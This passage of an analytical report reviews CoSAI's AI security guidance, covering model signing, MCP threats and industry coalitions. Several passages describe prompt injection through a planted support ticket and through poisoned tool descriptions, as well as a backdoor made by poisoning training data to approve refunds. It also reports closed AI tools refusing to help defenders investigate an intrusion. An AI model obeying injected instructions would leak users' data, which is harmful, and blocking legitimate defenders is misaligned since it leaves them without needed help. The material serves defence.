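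CIS's *MOSAIC Coalition Launches to Operationalize AI Security Standards and Reduce Industry Fragmentation* (2026) lists MOSAIC's aims as common definitions, alignment of existing guidance, clear best practices and help in applying them. Its members don't plan to write another framework. The members want to begin with basic terms such as safety, security and risk, and to tell one another what they are working on. The OWASP AI Exchange has contributed a taxonomy that links terms and controls across the participating standards.

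MOSAIC gives CoSAI a forum in which to check the risk map's links to NIST's and OWASP's frameworks with both bodies, which have not endorsed those links. This could repair a weakness in the map. But MOSAIC is deliberately light, with no added committees, and its founders announced no deadline or way to settle disputes, so practitioners will still have two definitions of "risk" if two members disagree and neither gives way.

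### The Open Secure AI Alliance

NVIDIA, a founding Premier Sponsor of CoSAI, launched its own group, the Open Secure AI Alliance, in late July 2026. The alliance began with more than 35 partners and had more than 120 members by 4 August, according to NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*. The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, was among the first to join, and the alliance's website carries the foundation's project banner.

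CoSAI mostly writes guidance, while the alliance's members mostly contribute software. NVIDIA's first contribution, for example, was a framework that makes an agent's behaviour easier to test and audit. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) attributes the foundation's support to the greater visibility and control that open tools give defenders.

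The alliance's main argument comes from a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* recounts that closed AI tools blocked the company's investigation because they could not tell a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran GLM 5.2, a model with downloadable weights, on its own machines, analysed more than 17,000 actions and contained the intrusion. NVIDIA concluded that defenders need capable models they can inspect, adapt and run themselves, and asked governments not to impose blanket restrictions on open frontier models.

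The incident is good evidence that a supplier's safeguards can hinder a defender when the defender most needs the model. It is weaker evidence that only open weights can solve the problem, since a supplier could also give vetted defenders a less restricted version of a closed model. NVIDIA also has a commercial interest in open weights, because companies that run their own models need chips.

More than half of CoSAI's leading sponsors joined the alliance. The table compares NVIDIA's partner list, which the company has extended since the launch, with CoSAI's Premier Sponsors as of February 2026 and its other founders.

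| CoSAI sponsors | On the alliance's list | Not on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Premier Sponsors | IBM, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Snyk, Trend Micro (as TrendAI), Zscaler | EY, Google, Meta, PayPal |
| Other founders | Amazon, Cisco, Cohere, Intel, Wiz | Anthropic, Chainguard, GenLab, OpenAI |

Reporters noticed the absences at once, and two put them in their headlines: Muncaster (2026), in *NVIDIA’s Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names*, and Uko (2026), in *OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic absent from Nvidia-led Open Secure AI Alliance*. StorageReview's *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Launches With 35+ Members* calls Google, OpenAI and Anthropic the three labs "most identified with frontier closed models". That may be why they avoided a campaign for open models, but this is an inference from how they make their money, and the companies haven't offered it as a reason. It also doesn't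 fully fit the evidence, since Microsoft and Amazon sell access to closed models and joined anyway, Wiz joined too, and NVIDIA itself wrote that the world needs both open and closed models.

Most sponsors can belong to both groups, so the groups compete mainly for their engineers' time. The absences matter more for the alliance's plan to learn from failures. A working group is drafting guidelines called Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), under which companies would confidentially report incidents and near misses involving agents. The organisers would warn those affected, look for controls that keep failing and publish recommendations. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic run some of the most widely used agents, and unless they report too, the exchange will miss many of the most important incidents.

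## What the coalition has published and who uses it

By mid-2026, all four of CoSAI's workstreams had published guidance. The first two surveys promised in CoSAI's charter (2024) were late. CoSAI's board approved *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain, V 1.0* (2025) on 12 June 2025 and *Preparing Defenders of AI Systems, V 1.0* (2025) on 14 July. The risk governance workstream took the longest to publish. It has no entry in CoSAI's *Security Guidance & Thought Leadership*, a list of publications up to January 2026, and its framework on shared responsibility came out in May 2026.

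The table compares the charter's aims with the main publications, using dates from CoSAI's review of its second year and CoSAI's later announcements.

| Workstream | Aim in the 2024 charter | Main publications |
|---|---|---|
| Supply chain | Evidence of who trained a model, how, and whether anyone has altered it since | Survey of risks and controls (June 2025); model signing (September 2025); Artifact Integrity Maturity Model (October 2026) |
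| Defenders | A guide to the investments needed against AI-assisted attacks | Survey for defenders (July 2025); incident response (October 2025); zero trust (September 2026) |
| Risk governance | A taxonomy of risks and controls, a checklist and a scorecard | CoSAI Risk Map (from September 2025); shared responsibility (May 2026) |
| Agents | Not in the charter | Design principles (July 2025); Model Context Protocol (January 2026, version 2.0 in September); agent identity (April 2026) |

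The supply chain workstream has kept closest to its aim. The founders wanted the defenders' workstream to produce a framework for countering the offensive abilities of AI models, but its 2025 paper is mainly about protecting an organisation's own AI systems and treats attackers' use of AI as one of three risks. The risk governance workstream got its taxonomy from Google. CoSAI planned a rubric for judging whether an organisation is ready to use AI securely, but none of the publications in the table is a rubric or a scorecard.

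### Model signing

Suppose the furniture retailer wants to run its chatbot on a model from a public hub, a website that distributes models. The retailer can't tell from a file of several billion numbers whether someone changed a few of them before the file arrived. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) explains how the model's producer can make such changes detectable.

A model usually consists of several files, including the weights, the settings and a tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model reads. For each file, the producer computes a hash, a short string of characters that changes if anything in the file changes. Portions of a very large file can be hashed separately, in parallel. The producer then lists the hashes in a manifest, converts the list to a standard form, and signs it with a private key. The signature goes in a separate file, so the method works with any model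 format.

CoSAI recommends OMS, a format from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), for signing models. OMS works with both traditional signing keys and short-lived certificates. The certificates reduce the damage from theft, because someone who steals a long-lived key can keep signing malicious models in the producer's name.

The retailer first decides whether it trusts the signer. It then verifies the signature, which shows that nobody has altered the manifest, and recomputes the hashes of the files on its own disk. If any hash differs from the one in the manifest, the check fails. CoSAI recommends running this check straight after the download and ideally again just before loading the model into memory. If a hub offers the same model in several formats, the retailer can check only the files it uses.

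A valid signature proves fairly little about the model itself. According to OpenSSF, it lets recipients verify that the model came from the expected source and that nobody has tampered with it since. Suppose a fraudster had poisoned the training data so that the chatbot approves any refund request containing a certain phrase. The producer, unaware of this, signs the finished weights, and the retailer's check succeeds. The check would also miss changes an insider made to the weights before signing. CoSAI therefore wants producers to sign as early as possible, and sees value in signing again at publication.

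Producers can add other claims to the signed record, such as which data they used or how the model scored on a test. The signature proves who made the claim, but not that it is true. Recipients can stop trusting a producer that made a false claim, but only after someone discovers that it was false.

CoSAI acknowledges that signing doesn't guarantee performance, fairness or robustness, but it overstates the benefits elsewhere. It describes the risk of a malicious hub altering a model as "completely eliminated". That is true only for recipients who check the signature, and a dishonest hub could still supply an old version with a known weakness and a valid signature. CoSAI also writes that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability", which is wrong, because signing a carelessly trained model mainly makes it easier to prove who produced it.

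The paper describes three levels of maturity. At the lowest level, an organisation signs each model as a finished product. At the middle level, it links signatures. For example, if the retailer fine-tunes the model, the original hashes no longer match, so it signs its own version and records which model it started from. At the highest level, software reads the signed claims and enforces the organisation's rules, for instance by rejecting any model trained on data from an untrusted source.

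### The Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard, developed by Anthropic and a community of programmers, for connecting AI applications to tools and data. The application runs a client that connects to a server, which is a program that offers tools such as a database search. The client gets a list of the server's tools with their names, descriptions and required inputs. The model uses the descriptions to choose a tool, the server runs it, and the model reads the result. An attacker who can change the descriptions or the results can therefore influence what the model does next.

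CoSAI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) sorts the threats to such connections into twelve categories. Two cover identity and access, two cover input handling, two cover data and code protection, and two cover the network. The remaining four are misplaced trust, uncontrolled resource use, the supply chain, and poor logging. The paper's abstract and OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Extensive Taxonomy for Model Context Protocol Security* (2026) both put the number of individual threats at nearly forty, but the paper's numbered list has 34.

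| Type of threat | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Specific to MCP | 7 | Poisoned tool descriptions; servers with names that imitate trusted ones |
| Known elsewhere, but different or worse with MCP | 8 | Prompt injection; users who approve requests without reading them |
| Conventional | 19 | Stolen credentials; missing encryption |

More than half of the threats are conventional, and two of the three incidents CoSAI describes in the paper came from familiar kinds of fault. At Asana, a maker of work-management software, a flaw in the separation between customers affected up to 1,000 enterprises. A flaw in a WordPress plugin let users gain rights they should not have had and affected more than 100,000 websites.

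The types also overlap. CoSAI classifies hidden instructions in a document or database as an MCP-specific attack called "resource content poisoning". This is the same attack as the email with a line in white type, and CoSAI's definition of prompt injection (middle row) already covers it.

The third incident was a demonstration in which researchers showed that instructions in a support ticket could make an AI coding tool expose private tables in Supabase, a database service. Suppose a developer at the retailer asks an assistant to summarise the open tickets, which it reads through an MCP server with full access to the company's database. An attacker has submitted a ticket telling the assistant to copy the table of customers' addresses into a reply the attacker can read.

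Some of CoSAI's controls apply before anyone connects to the server. The retailer should install only servers it has reviewed, verify their signatures, and run them in a sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can access. These controls are good defences against a malicious server but do little here, because the server is genuine and carries out the assistant's requests.

Restricting access is more useful. CoSAI advises having the server exchange the developer's access token, which proves what the developer may do, for a short-lived token with only the rights the task needs, in this case to read tickets. The server should not pass on the developer's own token. With the new token, the assistant can't open the table of addresses or post a reply. The exchange also leaves a record of who asked for what.

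The tool's design matters for the same reason. A tool that runs any database command lets the model request any table, but if the tool only lists open tickets, the attacker can't use it to read other tables. CoSAI warns developers not to rely on the model to enforce limits, since an attacker may manipulate it or the company may later replace it with a weaker one.

The retailer can also scan tickets for hidden instructions and require the developer to confirm each action. CoSAI suggests locking the confirmation prompt so that ordinary users can't turn it off. Scanning and confirmation have the same weaknesses here as in the email case. The retailer should also log each tool the assistant used, the inputs, and the prompt it was responding to.

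One recommendation seems excessive for a company like this. CoSAI writes that organisations "must" run MCP clients and servers in trusted execution environments, protected areas of a processor that shield a program even from the machine's administrator. This wouldn't stop the ticket attack, and CoSAI notes that such hardware can't protect against vulnerabilities in the code it runs. One of the workstream's four leads works for Intel, which sells this technology, a possible conflict of interest, although the paper also names AMD's competing product. On the other hand, an Anthropic employee helped edit the paper, and it still criticises Anthropic's protocol for making authentication optional and lacking fine-grained permissions.

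CoSAI left practical details for later papers. When it released version 2.0 in September 2026, it described the change as a move from a list of threats to a model "You Can Actually Audit Against". An organisation would have had trouble knowing what was enough to show that it had followed the January version.

### Agents' identities, incidents and AI-written code

After presenting the MCP paper at the RSAC security conference, CoSAI found most questions were about identity and permission, especially when a user's request passes through several systems. Its agent identity paper, dated April 2026 and promoted by CoSAI (2026) in May, addresses the problem of establishing which person or organisation an agent represents and what it may do for them. CoSAI was still working on the problem in September, when it reported hosting a session on a proposed standard for identity and delegation.

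The incident response framework gives security teams playbooks for attacks such as data poisoning, model theft and prompt injection, according to OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025). CoSAI's earlier paper for defenders shows why these attacks need separate playbooks. A team can't stop a prompt injection by blocking a malicious internet address, so it may have to restrict access to the model, filter its output and save the prompts as evidence. Afterwards, it must work out which decisions the compromised model influenced.

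CoSAI wrote the shared responsibility framework to address the disputes that follow a failure, when the model's provider blames the configuration, the cloud provider blames its customer, and the application team blames the model. The framework divides duties so that organisations can settle who is responsible for what before a failure occurs.

Cisco developed Project CodeGuard to make AI-generated code more secure and donated it to the coalition in February 2026, according to CoSAI's *News & Blogs*. Google likewise developed the risk map before donating it. CoSAI's risk governance workstream also has a special interest group on AI-assisted programming.

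### Evidence of use

NVIDIA is the best example of a company that does what CoSAI recommends. Since March 2025 it has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue using OMS, a format it had helped define at OpenSSF. But it began six months before CoSAI's board approved the signing paper. Maruseac, a Google engineer who edited that paper, also helped announce the first stable release of OpenSSF's signing library. NVIDIA's example shows that a large publisher can sign its models routinely, but not that CoSAI's guidance has changed anyone's practice.

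Much of the praise for CoSAI's papers comes from people who helped produce them. In *AI Systems Are Only as Secure as Their Supply Chains*, Roth (2025) wrote that the supply chain paper outlines "a powerful truth". Roth is an executive at Thomson Reuters, a sponsor that contributed to the paper. Molloy and Wampler (2025) summarised the MCP paper in a guide for the AI Alliance and called it the most comprehensive analysis of the protocol's threats to date. Molloy, who co-leads the workstream that wrote the paper, and Wampler both work at IBM.

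The software consultancy Thoughtworks (2025), a more detached observer, included SAIF in the November 2025 edition of its Technology Radar, a regular review of tools and methods. It rated SAIF "Assess", which means that it considers the framework worth examining but stops short of recommending adoption. Thoughtworks called SAIF "a concise, actionable playbook" and particularly liked its attention to agents. Commentators had complained in 2023 that SAIF lacked detail, and the risk map and the material on agents seem to have answered that complaint for at least one experienced reader. SAIF is not in the current edition, but this isn't a downgrade, because Thoughtworks doesn't have time to review every earlier entry and says that recent ones are probably still relevant.

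Activity on GitHub gives a rough idea of interest among programmers. In July 2026 CoSAI's repository for agents had 120 stars, which work like bookmarks, and 40 forks, which are copies that people make to change or build on. The risk map had 92 stars and 35 forks, and the risk governance repository had 34 stars and 5 forks. These numbers are small for a coalition sponsored by several of the world's largest technology companies, but they probably understate readership, since a security manager can download a paper without starring or forking a repository. The counts are more useful for comparing repositories, and the one with the most stars and forks belongs to the agents workstream, which was not in the original charter.

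A paper doesn't become a formal standard when CoSAI's board approves it. OASIS Open labels the signing paper a "Non-Standards Track Work Product", so it is advice, and the patent provisions of OASIS Open's intellectual property policy don't apply to it. NIST works with CoSAI on shared definitions in MOSAIC, but that doesn't mean NIST endorses CoSAI's papers.

Stars, summaries and favourable ratings don't show whether the guidance prevents attacks. Neither the signing paper nor the MCP paper includes a test of how much its controls reduce attacks. Filters and approval prompts need such a test more than limits on access do. Researchers could submit the same hundred poisoned tickets to an assistant with and without each control, and count how often it leaked data. The effect on real companies would be harder to measure, because those that follow CoSAI's advice probably also spend more on security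 in general.
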